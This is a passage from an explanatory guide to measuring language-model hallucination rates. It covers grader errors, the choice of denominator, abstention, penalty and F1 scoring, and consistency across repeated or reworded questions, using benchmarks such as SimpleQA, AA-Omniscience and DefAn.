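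A grader whose errors go mostly in one direction will bias the measured hallucination rate. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests models on legal questions, with official answers as the reference. The grader and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The grader rejected another 10.8% that people accepted, and accepted 0.9% that people rejected, so the share of incorrect answers was 37.9% according to the grader and 28.0% according to people. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. They would not have counted as hallucinations if there had been a third grade for incomplete answers.

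### Agreement with the reference or with the facts

Part of this variation comes from what people checked the responses against. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, they compared each response with the reference answer. In the main test by Feng and colleagues, they saw only the question and the response, and looked up the facts themselves. A grader that follows the reference answer perfectly can still do badly when people look up the facts themselves, because the reference may be incomplete or out of date.

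The answers in that test came from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), which collected five systems' responses to two sets of trivia and search questions. Feng and colleagues sampled 998 of these responses and had people label 400 of them. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers originally labeled incorrect are true.

They also built a grader, FactForm. If a response matches the reference answer, FactForm accepts it unless it makes a false statement about what was asked. If the response doesn't match, FactForm uses a short note that a language model has written from Wikipedia passages. The search for those passages uses only the question, so the response can't affect which ones are found. The grader then fills in a form with fixed options, and a program converts the form into a score between 0 and 1.

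The last column below shows the hallucination rate that each grader would report for a model that is really wrong 40% of the time.

| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% | 89% |
| Response contains the reference answer | 28% | 6% | 55% |
| Language model that sees the reference answers | 20% | 3% | 51% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% | 42% |

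(FactForm's figures are average scores, and the sample may include more disputed answers than an ordinary test would.)

FactForm's advantage comes from answers that the references had wrongly excluded. On answers originally labeled correct, the simpler model grader made fewer errors and cost about a quarter as much to run. FactForm's extra step is probably worth it for questions scraped from old datasets, but may not be for a benchmark with carefully checked reference answers.

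Some graders can also reply that they cannot judge a response. Leaving those responses out would usually raise the hallucination rate, because between 79% and 89% of them were right in earlier tests by Feng and colleagues.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Even with a good grader, false alarms make up a large share of the rejections when the model is very accurate. In Wei and colleagues' audit of the reference answers, ChatGPT rejected only 15 of the third trainer's roughly 960 correct answers, or 1.6%. But the trainer made so few mistakes that these 15 were more than a quarter of the 56 rejections.

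Suppose a grader rejects 2% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one:

| True hallucination rate | Reported rate | Share of reported hallucinations that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.0% | 2% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 7% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 28% |

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) found an even larger share of false alarms in a different kind of task. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and checked them against passages retrieved from European guidelines. The researchers reviewed all 606 cases in which GPT-4.1-mini flagged a claim as contradicting the guidelines on the first pass, and a doctor confirmed those that looked like hallucinations.

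| What the audit found | Flagged instances |
|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 (47%) |
| Checker's error: the claim agreed with the guidelines | 235 (39%) |
| Claim correct according to another source | 50 (8%) |
| Claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 (6%) |

Trusting the checker would have roughly doubled the hallucination count. A second, stronger model confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but it also repeated 113 of the checker's 235 errors.

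These figures shouldn't be applied to graders for short answers. The cardiology checker had no stored reference answer, so it had to decide whether a sentence about a dose or a group of patients conflicted with any of five retrieved passages, which is much harder than comparing two years. Its 235 errors were also spread over many claims. The pipeline accepted 14,274 claims, and a blind check of 100 of them suggests that about 97% were right, so the errors are less than 2% of the right claims, a rate similar to ChatGPT's in the SimpleQA audit.

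### Checking a grader by hand

Grading accuracy depends on the questions, the responses and the grader, so evaluators should check their own grader instead of relying on a published figure. A random sample of all responses is poor for this check because it may contain very few with a rare grade. The following procedure combines the sampling methods used in several of the studies above.

1. **Fix the grader.** Record the model version, the prompt and the temperature, and don't change them after the check. Feng and colleagues found that another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, declined to grade 8% to 13% of answers when given their simpler graders' prompts.
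2. **Sample by grade and answer type.** Three grades and four answer types make 12 groups. Drawing 25 responses at random from each gives 300 per model tested. If a group has fewer than 25, take them all.
3. **Hide the grades.** Two people label each response independently. They see the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the grade or the name of the model that wrote it.
4. **Ask about the reference and the facts separately.** The readers first grade the response against the reference answer, which tests the grader. They then look up the fact, which tests the reference answer. A third person settles any disagreements.
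5. **Weight the results.** Each group counts in proportion to its share of all responses.
6. **Report both kinds of error.** Give the share of right answers that the grader marked incorrect and the share of wrong answers that it accepted, for each answer type and each model.

Weighting matters because the sample contains far more of the rare grades than the full set does. Here is an example for one model with 1,000 responses, leaving out answer types to keep it short:

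| Grade | Responses | Checked | Wrong grades found | Estimated wrong grades in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 100 | 2 | 12 |
| Incorrect | 350 | 100 | 10 | 35 |
| Not attempted | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 22 | 57 |

Without weighting, the grader's error rate looks like 22 out of 250, or 8.8%. The weighted estimate is 5.7%. The same counts can also be used to correct the hallucination rate.

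Sampling by answer type shows whether the grader is stricter with some kinds of answer. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of both date and name questions, and the grader rejects 1% of right dates but 8% of right names. With no other errors, the reported rates are 40.6% for dates and 44.8% for names, so the model appears worse at names even though its true error rates are equal.

If there is time to read more responses, disagreements between two graders can show which ones to check. Feng and colleagues had people label all 167 answers on which their graders disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest. In the cardiology audit, the doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 accepted claims that the second model had disputed and in 2 of the 89 others. Disputed responses need their own weight in the estimated error rate. The doctor found 5 errors in the 100 sampled claims, but the weighted estimate was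 3.2%, because disputed claims were much rarer among all accepted claims than in the sample.

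## Computing the rate: abstentions, denominators and averages

After grading, an evaluator has counts of correct, incorrect and not attempted responses. Three common formulas turn these counts into a hallucination rate. All three use the number of incorrect responses as the numerator, but their denominators differ, so they treat abstentions differently.

### Three denominators

| Rate | Formula | What it estimates |
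|---|---|---|
| Over all questions | incorrect ÷ all questions | how often a question like these gets a wrong answer |
| Over attempted questions | incorrect ÷ (correct + incorrect) | how often an answer is wrong, once the model has given one |
| Over questions not answered correctly | incorrect ÷ (incorrect + not attempted) | how often a model that fails to give the right answer states a wrong one instead of abstaining |

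With one response per question, the rate over all questions equals DefAn's FCH rate. OpenAI uses the rate over all questions in its system cards. Evaluators who use SimpleQA usually publish the share of attempted questions that the model got right, and subtracting that from 100% gives the rate over attempted questions. AA-Omniscience divides by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

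The 2025 SimpleQA Verified results show how much the choice matters. The models are old now, but Haas and colleagues published enough detail to calculate all three rates.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.3% | 50.9% | 19.2% |
| Incorrect | 43.6% | 43.7% | 16.3% |
| Not attempted | 1.1% | 5.4% | 64.5% |
| **Rate over all questions** | 43.6% | 43.7% | 16.3% |
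| **Rate over attempted questions** | 44.1% | 46.2% | 45.9% |
| **Rate over questions not answered correctly** | 97.5% | 89.0% | 20.2% |

Each formula ranks the models differently. Over all questions, Claude Opus 4 does best, followed by Gemini and GPT-5. Over attempted questions, the order is Gemini, Claude, GPT-5. Over questions not answered correctly, it is Claude, GPT-5, Gemini. Some gaps are tiny, such as the single wrong answer in 1,000 questions that separates Gemini and GPT-5. The large gaps arise because Claude abstained on almost two thirds of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as the other two.

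The three formulas can rank two models differently only if the models differ in accuracy. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both answered 10.2% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 Nano abstained on 57.8% and Flash Lite on 16.0%. GPT-5 Nano therefore has the lower hallucination rate under all three formulas, with 32% against 74% over all questions, 76% against 88% over attempted questions, and 36% against 82% over questions not answered correctly.

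Each rate can mislead in extreme cases. A model that answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 990 right has a rate of 1% over both all questions and attempted questions, but 100% over questions not answered correctly, because it never abstained. A model that answers one question correctly and abstains on the other 999 has a rate of 0% on all three.

A reader who knows a model's accuracy and one of the rates can usually work out the others. For the rate over questions not answered correctly, the conversion is

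share of all questions answered incorrectly = rate × (1 − accuracy)

For Claude Opus 4, this gives 20.2% × 80.8%, or 16.3%.

### AA-Omniscience

The original AA-Omniscience, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. SimpleQA's standard prompt contains only the question, so the two benchmarks would probably produce different abstention rates even with the same questions.

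Jackson and colleagues report three figures for each model. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions, they are:

- accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, including those with partially correct answers. The Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, an incorrect answer subtracts one, and any other response scores zero.

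This table covers four models from the launch results. The accuracy and hallucination rate columns contain published figures, except for the 49%, which follows from Claude Opus 4.1's published index of 4.8. The last two columns are calculated from those two columns and leave out partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Rate over all questions | Rate over attempted questions |
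|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | about 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but the share of wrong answers among those it gives is the highest. Jackson and colleagues fairly call it more reliable than models of similar accuracy. They also suggest that such models may suit workflows with search tools, since a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can look up what is missing. But a reader who can't check an answer has more reason to doubt it if it comes from Haiku than if it comes from Grok 4.

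News reports tend to quote the hallucination rate without its denominator. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy on the benchmark, 57%, and a "shockingly high" hallucination rate of 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the 43% of questions it didn't get right, which is 37% of all questions. Without the denominator, readers can easily take 86% to be the share of its answers that were false.

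The benchmark has since changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected some faulty questions and added new ones. It also replaced the grader, originally Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models have a lower net score on version 1.1 because the questions are harder, so its figures aren't comparable with the ones above.

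Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the standings, which were as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Leading models |
|---|---|
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2 at three effort settings: 67 (Max), 65 (Xhigh), 64 (High) |
| Accuracy | the same three: 79%, 78%, 77% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) 4%, Gemini 4 Argon (High) 4%, LFM3-1.7B 8% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score but not one of the three lowest hallucination rates. At the Max setting, it answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so about 12% of its responses were incorrect. Dividing that 12% by the 21% of responses that weren't correct gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the actual rate could be between 51% and 63%. As a share of attempted questions, its rate is about 13%.

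The page also reports an average difference of 0.2 points between net scores on the public and private questions, across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1 in October 2026. The two sets are therefore about equally hard, so if a later model does much better on the public questions, contamination is a likely explanation.

### Two quirks of AA-Omniscience's rate

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate. Its name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a small fraction of what leading models have. A model of that size can't store many specialist facts, but it can have a low hallucination rate by abstaining on nearly every question. Suppose a small model gets 5% of the questions right and has a rate of 8%. It then gives wrong answers to 7.6% of all questions (8% of the remaining 95%), so more of its answers are wrong than right.

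Kalai and colleagues point out that knowing less can make it simpler to decide when to abstain. If a question is in Māori, a small model with no Māori at all can just admit that, while one that has learned a little of the language must work out how far to trust its answer. The low rate reflects a useful habit of admitting ignorance, but it doesn't show whether the model is useful for answering questions.

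The other quirk is that a model can raise its hallucination rate by learning more:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 80 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 40 | 10 |
| Rate over all questions | 10% | 10% |
| Rate over attempted questions | 17% | 11% |
| **Rate over questions not answered correctly** | **20%** | **50%** |
| Net score | 40 | 70 |

The model has learned the answers to 30 questions it used to abstain on, and makes no new errors. Its hallucination rate more than doubles because the same ten errors now make up half of a much smaller group.

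This can affect a model's overall ranking. AA-Omniscience contributes 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted score for general ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. On the figures above, Claude Fable 5.2 earns 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.1 for its hallucination rate, a total of 10.0. Suppose a new version also learned the right answers to the remaining 9% of questions, where Fable 5.2 abstained or was partially correct. It would earn 8.8 points for accuracy but none for its hallucination rate, which would now be 100%. Its total would fall by more than a point, even though it knew more and made no new mistakes. (Learning the answers to questions it currently gets wrong would help on both counts.)

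Faulty reference answers also affect the best models more when the rate is computed over questions not answered correctly. Suppose 3% of questions have a wrong reference answer and a model gives the true answer to all of them. Its rate over all questions rises by three percentage points. If the model is marked correct on 79% of questions, those 3% are a seventh of the remaining 21%, so they account for about 14 points of its rate over questions not answered correctly. At 20% accuracy, they account for about 4 points.

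There is still a good argument for the AA-Omniscience formula. The rate over all questions mixes knowledge with restraint, because it falls both when a model learns answers it used to get wrong and when it abstains where it used to guess wrongly. Dividing by only the questions a model did not answer correctly is meant to isolate restraint. This works reasonably well for models of similar accuracy. When accuracy differs, each model's rate covers a different set of questions, and the strongest models' rates cover only the hardest ones.

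### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Many benchmarks avoid these problems by reporting only accuracy, but then a model gets no credit for abstaining. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none. Whatever the model's confidence, guessing can't lower its expected score and will nearly always raise it.

In the OpenAI comparison described earlier, o4-mini gave two more correct answers per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but also 49 more incorrect ones. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still rank o4-mini higher.

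Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeated the comparison in an expanded version of the research paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026). They added a condition in which they told the models in the prompt that only correct answers earn credit, so the models should make their best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
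|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini was less accurate than the other model only because it abstained more. When both models guessed, it was slightly more accurate. When guessing, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 than before, but got only about 6 of them right. Adding one instruction to the prompt raised its hallucination rate over all questions from 20.8% to 76.7%, so a published rate means little without the prompt. Even when the prompt contained only the question, the figures differed from those OpenAI published in 2025, probably because the settings were different. In OpenAI's figures, the model abstained on 52% of the same benchmark.

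Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive keeps hallucinations common, because developers choose data and training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores. Of the ten benchmarks they examined from popular leaderboards, nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which scores replies on a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply may score 3 or 4 and a fair reply containing hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so guessing may earn a higher score than abstaining there too.

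The *Nature* paper also tests whether accuracy discourages developers from adopting a fix. The fix is simple. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. The researchers tried this with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. (The incorrect shares below are calculated from the published scores.)

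| Model | Correct: before → after | Incorrect: before → after | Correct minus incorrect: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The fix cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives every model a higher score with the fix than without it.

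### Penalty scores

Subtracting points for errors is an old idea from school exams, and Wei and colleagues suggested it for SimpleQA. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *p* points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × p

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

q > p ÷ (1 + p)

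With p = 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, a model gains by answering when it is more than 50% sure, but with p = 9 it has to be more than 90% sure. The table shows the SimpleQA Verified results under four penalties, as scores per 100 questions.

| Points lost per error | Answering pays above | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55.3 | 50.9 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 11.7 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
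| 3 | 75% | −75.5 | −80.2 | −29.7 |
| 9 | 90% | −337.1 | −342.4 | −127.5 |

Gemini scores higher than Claude until the penalty reaches about 1.3 points per error, after which Claude scores higher. By that point both scores are negative, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would outscore both models.

The prompts didn't tell the models about any of these penalties. Kalai and colleagues think they should, and propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might say that an error loses 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more when the penalty is high. The researchers tested the four models this way with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency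 check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model used it to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

### The loophole in the F-score

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified use the F1 score as their main measure. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which looks like a way to reward both knowledge and caution. With N questions in total, A attempted and C correct, it simplifies to

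F = 2C ÷ (N + A)

Answering one more question adds 1 to A and, on average, q to C. The expected score goes up whenever

q > F ÷ 2

Claude Opus 4 had an F1 of 28.3%, so it could have raised its score by guessing whenever it was more than about 14% sure. If it had guessed on all 645 questions it skipped and got 20% right, it would have added 129 correct answers and 516 wrong ones. Its F1 would have risen from 28.3% to 32.1%, and its hallucination rate over all questions from 16.3% to 67.9%.

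The threshold is also lower for models that know less, which is the opposite of what a metric should do to discourage bluffing. Even a near-perfect model would need to be only 50% sure before guessing. The F1 score is still better than plain accuracy because it discourages guesses with very little chance of being right, but a high F1 is not evidence of a low hallucination rate.

### Objections to penalties

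Setting a penalty means judging how bad a wrong answer is, and this varies. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They consider a 50% threshold arguably better than the usual 0%, but not right for every use. The evaluator can report scores at several penalties, as they do, but then loses the convenience of a single ranking.

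There is also a case for not penalising wrong answers at all in some fields. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that attempts that might fail are useful in tasks such as writing new code, where someone can test the result. There is rarely such a test for a made-up date, so this argument matters little for short factual questions.

Open rubrics have a separate weakness, which the *Nature* paper acknowledges. Users seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a score obtained with a stated penalty may not predict behaviour in ordinary conversation. A model could learn to follow scoring rules in tests and still guess when no rule is given. Evaluators interested in everyday behaviour probably also need to test without a stated rule, since that is closer to normal use.

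Models that behave very differently can also get the same net score. A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0, as does one that never answers. At launch, only three of the 36 models on AA-Omniscience scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but say it is rare in practice, since the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next attempted 65%.

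All of these scores treat a hedged answer as either an attempt or an abstention. An evaluator can instead ask the model for a confidence percentage and calculate its calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence departs from actual accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues show that calibration error can't replace a hallucination rate, because a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error of zero, while one that is always right and always reports 0% confidence has the worst possible error.

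### Pooled and per-domain averages

If a benchmark covers several domains or answer types, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine their results. A pooled rate gives every response equal weight, while a per-domain average is the mean of the domains' separate rates and gives every domain equal weight.

DefAn's domains differ so much in size that the two can be far apart. Of its 68,093 public prompts, 44,618 (66%) belong to three numeric domains: university rankings, mathematics and the Australian census. The other five domains share the remaining 23,475. Suppose a model is wrong on 90% of the prompts in each numeric domain and 35% in each of the others:

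| Method | Weight of the numeric domains | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over prompts | 66% | 71% |
| Averaged over domains | 38% (3 of 8) | 56% |

Neither the pooled rate nor the per-domain average is more correct. The pooled rate depends on how many rows the source tables happened to contain, and university rankings alone supply almost a third of the prompts. The per-domain average gives the 915 prompts about conference venues as much weight as the 21,495 about rankings, so a few unusual questions can change it. If the evaluator knows what users ask about, weighting the domains to match is better than either. Otherwise, publishing the rate for each domain lets readers choose their own weights.

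Pooling is riskier with the rate over attempted questions, because a model's abstentions then determine the weights. Suppose two models are each wrong in 10% of the dates they give and 50% of the numbers. Both give 100 answers in all:

| | Dates answered | Numbers answered | Wrong answers | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 9 + 5 | 14% |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 5 + 25 | 30% |

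Model B's pooled rate is twice as high only because it attempts more number questions. Model A could be slightly worse on both dates and numbers and still have the lower pooled rate. Averaging the date and number rates with equal weight gives 30% for both models. The rate over questions not answered correctly has the same problem, since its denominator also depends on the model, but the rate over all questions avoids it as long as every model gets the same questions.

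### What to publish with a rate

Most of the confusion in this section would disappear if evaluators published counts. A reader can calculate any of the rates or scores above from the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted responses, but can't recover the counts from a lone percentage. A report should therefore include:

- the four counts, for each domain or answer type as well as overall
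- the formula, written out, because "hallucination rate" alone could mean any of the three
- the exact prompt, including anything it says about guessing, abstaining or penalties
- the version of the benchmark and the date of the test
- how the evaluator combined domains, if the headline figure is an average

If there is room for only one rate, the safest choice is the rate over all questions, with the accuracy beside it. For example, a report could say, "Without tools or any instruction about guessing, Claude Opus 4 answered 192 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified (2025) correctly, answered 163 incorrectly and abstained on 645, a hallucination rate of 16.3% over all questions."

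## Rewording and repeating questions, and the margin of error

A language model can give different answers to the same question. A rate computed from one response per question doesn't show this variation, so some benchmarks include each question several times, in the same words or reworded. The extra responses show how stable a model's answers are, but they make the hallucination rate only slightly more precise.

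### Fifteen answers about Kobe University

Gemini 1.0 Pro's 15 responses about Kobe University, from the earlier *DefAn* example, fall into four groups. The reference answer is 386.

| Kind of answer | Responses | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rank | 386, 386th, a sentence giving 386th | 3 |
| Wrong rank | 334 (four times), 62, 195, 467 | 7 |
| Band of ranks | 601–650, 801–1000 | 2 |
| Denial | three sentences stating that QS did not rank or list the university | 3 |

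The last three rows are the 12 errors behind the FCH rate of 0.80.

The prompts asked for "the exact numeric rank only", and 5 of the 15 responses ignored this, a format failure rate of 0.33. The five seem to be the full sentences:

| | Followed the format | Format failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 8 | 4 |

The two rates overlap, so they shouldn't be added (the total would be 113%). The format failure rate also depends on how strictly the program applies the instruction. Counting the two bands as failures, because they aren't exact ranks, would raise the rate to 7/15. Also counting "334th" and "386th", because they aren't bare numbers, would raise it to 9/15.

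The journal version of *DefAn* prints the same example with three responses reworded. One denial now reads "Kobe University is located in Japan." That sentence is true but doesn't give a rank, so it would count as not attempted under a three-grade scheme, and the rate over all questions would be 11/15, or 0.73. The journal version still counts 12 errors.

### Two definitions of consistency

Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when someone rewords or repeats a question. The *DefAn* preprint defines it as the share of responses that give the most common answer. For the Kobe question, the most common answer is 334, given in 4 of 15 responses, so consistency is 0.27. The journal version instead scores a question 1 if all 15 answers agree and 0 otherwise, so the Kobe question scores 0. Both versions then average the scores over questions.

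The journal's results table doesn't seem to follow the journal's definition. For the six models already in the preprint, it repeats the preprint's figures, except that every 0.07 is now 0.00 and three of Gemini's figures are different. The same figures can't be right under both rules. Even a question with 15 different answers scores 1/15 under the preprint's rule, so that rule gives a higher average unless the model is perfectly consistent. For example, Zephyr has 0.13 on university rankings in both versions. If that is the average share of the most common answer, at most about 7% of the questions could have had 15 matching answers.

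The journal version added GPT-4o and seems to have scored it under the new rule. GPT-4o was right on 96% of the hidden Sports prompts, so its most common answer to each question must account for at least 96% of responses on average. Its consistency score of 0.56 is therefore impossible under the preprint's rule. It is plausible under the journal's, since about 40 wrong responses spread over 67 questions could easily make 30 of them inconsistent. If so, the table mixes two measures, and Gemini's score of 0.91 on the same questions is not evidence that it was more consistent than GPT-4o.

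Some of the older figures may also understate consistency. Mixtral was right on 80% of the public Sports prompts, but its consistency score was only 0.19, and it did not follow the requested format in 95% of those responses. The most likely explanation is that the program compared whole sentences and so counted "Brazil won" and "The winner was Brazil" as different answers.

### Why every model scored 0.07 on the census

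In the *DefAn* preprint, all six models have a consistency score of 0.07 on census questions, in both the public and hidden sets. This is the lowest possible score, 1/15 rounded to two decimals. A score that rounds to 0.07 is below 0.075, so each model must have given 15 different answers to at least 87% of the questions.

It would be surprising if six such different models almost never repeated a population figure. Guesses tend to cluster on round numbers, and even in the Kobe example Gemini gave the same wrong rank four times. Llama 2 scored 0.94 on Sports, so its answers didn't usually vary much from one wording to the next. Still, the models may have invented a new population figure each time, since there are millions of possible figures and none of the models seems to have known the right ones.

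A processing error could also produce this pattern. If the script grouped prompts incorrectly, each set of 15 could contain questions about different regions or age groups, which would have different correct answers. The script may also have split numbers at their commas, or failed to extract them and recorded a default score. If it compared whole sentences, that could explain the result for Zephyr and Mixtral, whose responses never followed the format, but not for Gemini, whose public census responses followed it 99% of the time.

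The models' responses are public, so anyone can check this by reading the 15 answers to a few census questions. Until someone does, the 0.07 is weak evidence about the models. The 0.00 in the journal version is less surprising, because one different answer is enough to produce it.

### Wording or chance?

DefAn has one response for each wording, so a difference between two responses could come from the wording or from randomness in how models choose words. Gemini denied that Kobe University had a rank when prompts asked how it "fared", where it "placed" and what its "rating" was. The first two wordings keep the question's meaning, but "rating" could also mean the stars that QS awards universities.

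The journal version of *DefAn* checks the wordings by having GPT-4.5 rate their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.913. But an average over thousands of prompts can't rule out a few that changed the question, and under the journal's rule one bad wording can turn a consistency score of 1 into 0.

To separate the two causes, an evaluator can ask each wording several times. Here are two models that each give the right answer in half of 20 responses:

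| | Wording A, asked 10 times | Wording B, asked 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Model sensitive to wording | 10 correct | 0 correct |
| Model that varies by chance | 5 correct | 5 correct |

With one response per wording, the two models could look identical. Wording B may have caused the first model's errors, which a better prompt could fix. The second model probably hasn't learned the fact reliably.

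### Are common answers more often right?

Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times. They took the most frequent answer to each question and compared its frequency with how often such answers were correct. For all the models, more frequent answers were more often correct. Frequency matched accuracy most closely for OpenAI's o1-preview, so an answer it gave 70 times out of 100 had roughly a 70% chance of being correct.

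A low frequency is therefore a useful warning sign. If Gemini had been equally well calibrated, the 27% frequency of "334" would have suggested that it was probably wrong. But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since a model can repeat an error from its training data every time. Fifteen answers of "334" would have had perfect consistency under both of DefAn's definitions and an FCH rate of 1.

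An evaluator who runs each question several times should also avoid replacing the responses with their most common answer without disclosing it. For Kobe, this would raise the rate from 80% to 100%, because the most common answer is wrong. For a question that a model gets right in nine of 15 responses, it would lower the rate from 40% to zero. The resulting rate would describe a system that takes a vote, but most chatbot users see only one response.

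### Requiring every answer to be right

Some tests combine consistency and accuracy by giving credit only if a model is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such test, from Google DeepMind. It has 544 easy prompts, most involving a picture, in 136 families of four. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. Each family starts from one question. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the other three prompts change the wording, objects or layout, so they aren't all rewordings in DefAn's sense.

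Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best had these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Family score if one success in repeated attempts is enough | 100% |
| Family score if the model must succeed every time, on all four prompts | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the strictest measure, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

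These figures don't estimate how often models invent dates or names, because problems with visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also kept a starting question only if at least one of five older models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the exam contains questions on which models are likely to be unreliable. The exam does show that even the best current models sometimes fail at easy tasks they are able to do.

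The strict measure also depends on how many answers it requires. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent errors gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 15 in a row 63% of the time. If all its errors fall on the same few questions, both figures stay at 97%. Scores from tests with different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable.

An evaluator with many responses can calculate the score for any smaller number. If *c* of *n* responses to a question are right, the chance that *k* of them, drawn at random, are all right is

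C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k). For Kobe, with 3 right out of 15:

| Responses drawn | At least one right | All right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 37% | 3% |
| 3 | 52% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 64% | 0% |

*MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark modelled on SimpleQA, reports both extremes for up to 32 responses per question. It treats a widening gap between them as a sign of unstable answers, but not as direct evidence about what happens inside the model. The single-response figure still matters most for a hallucination rate, because it is the chance that a user who asks once gets a wrong answer.

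### Asking again on another day

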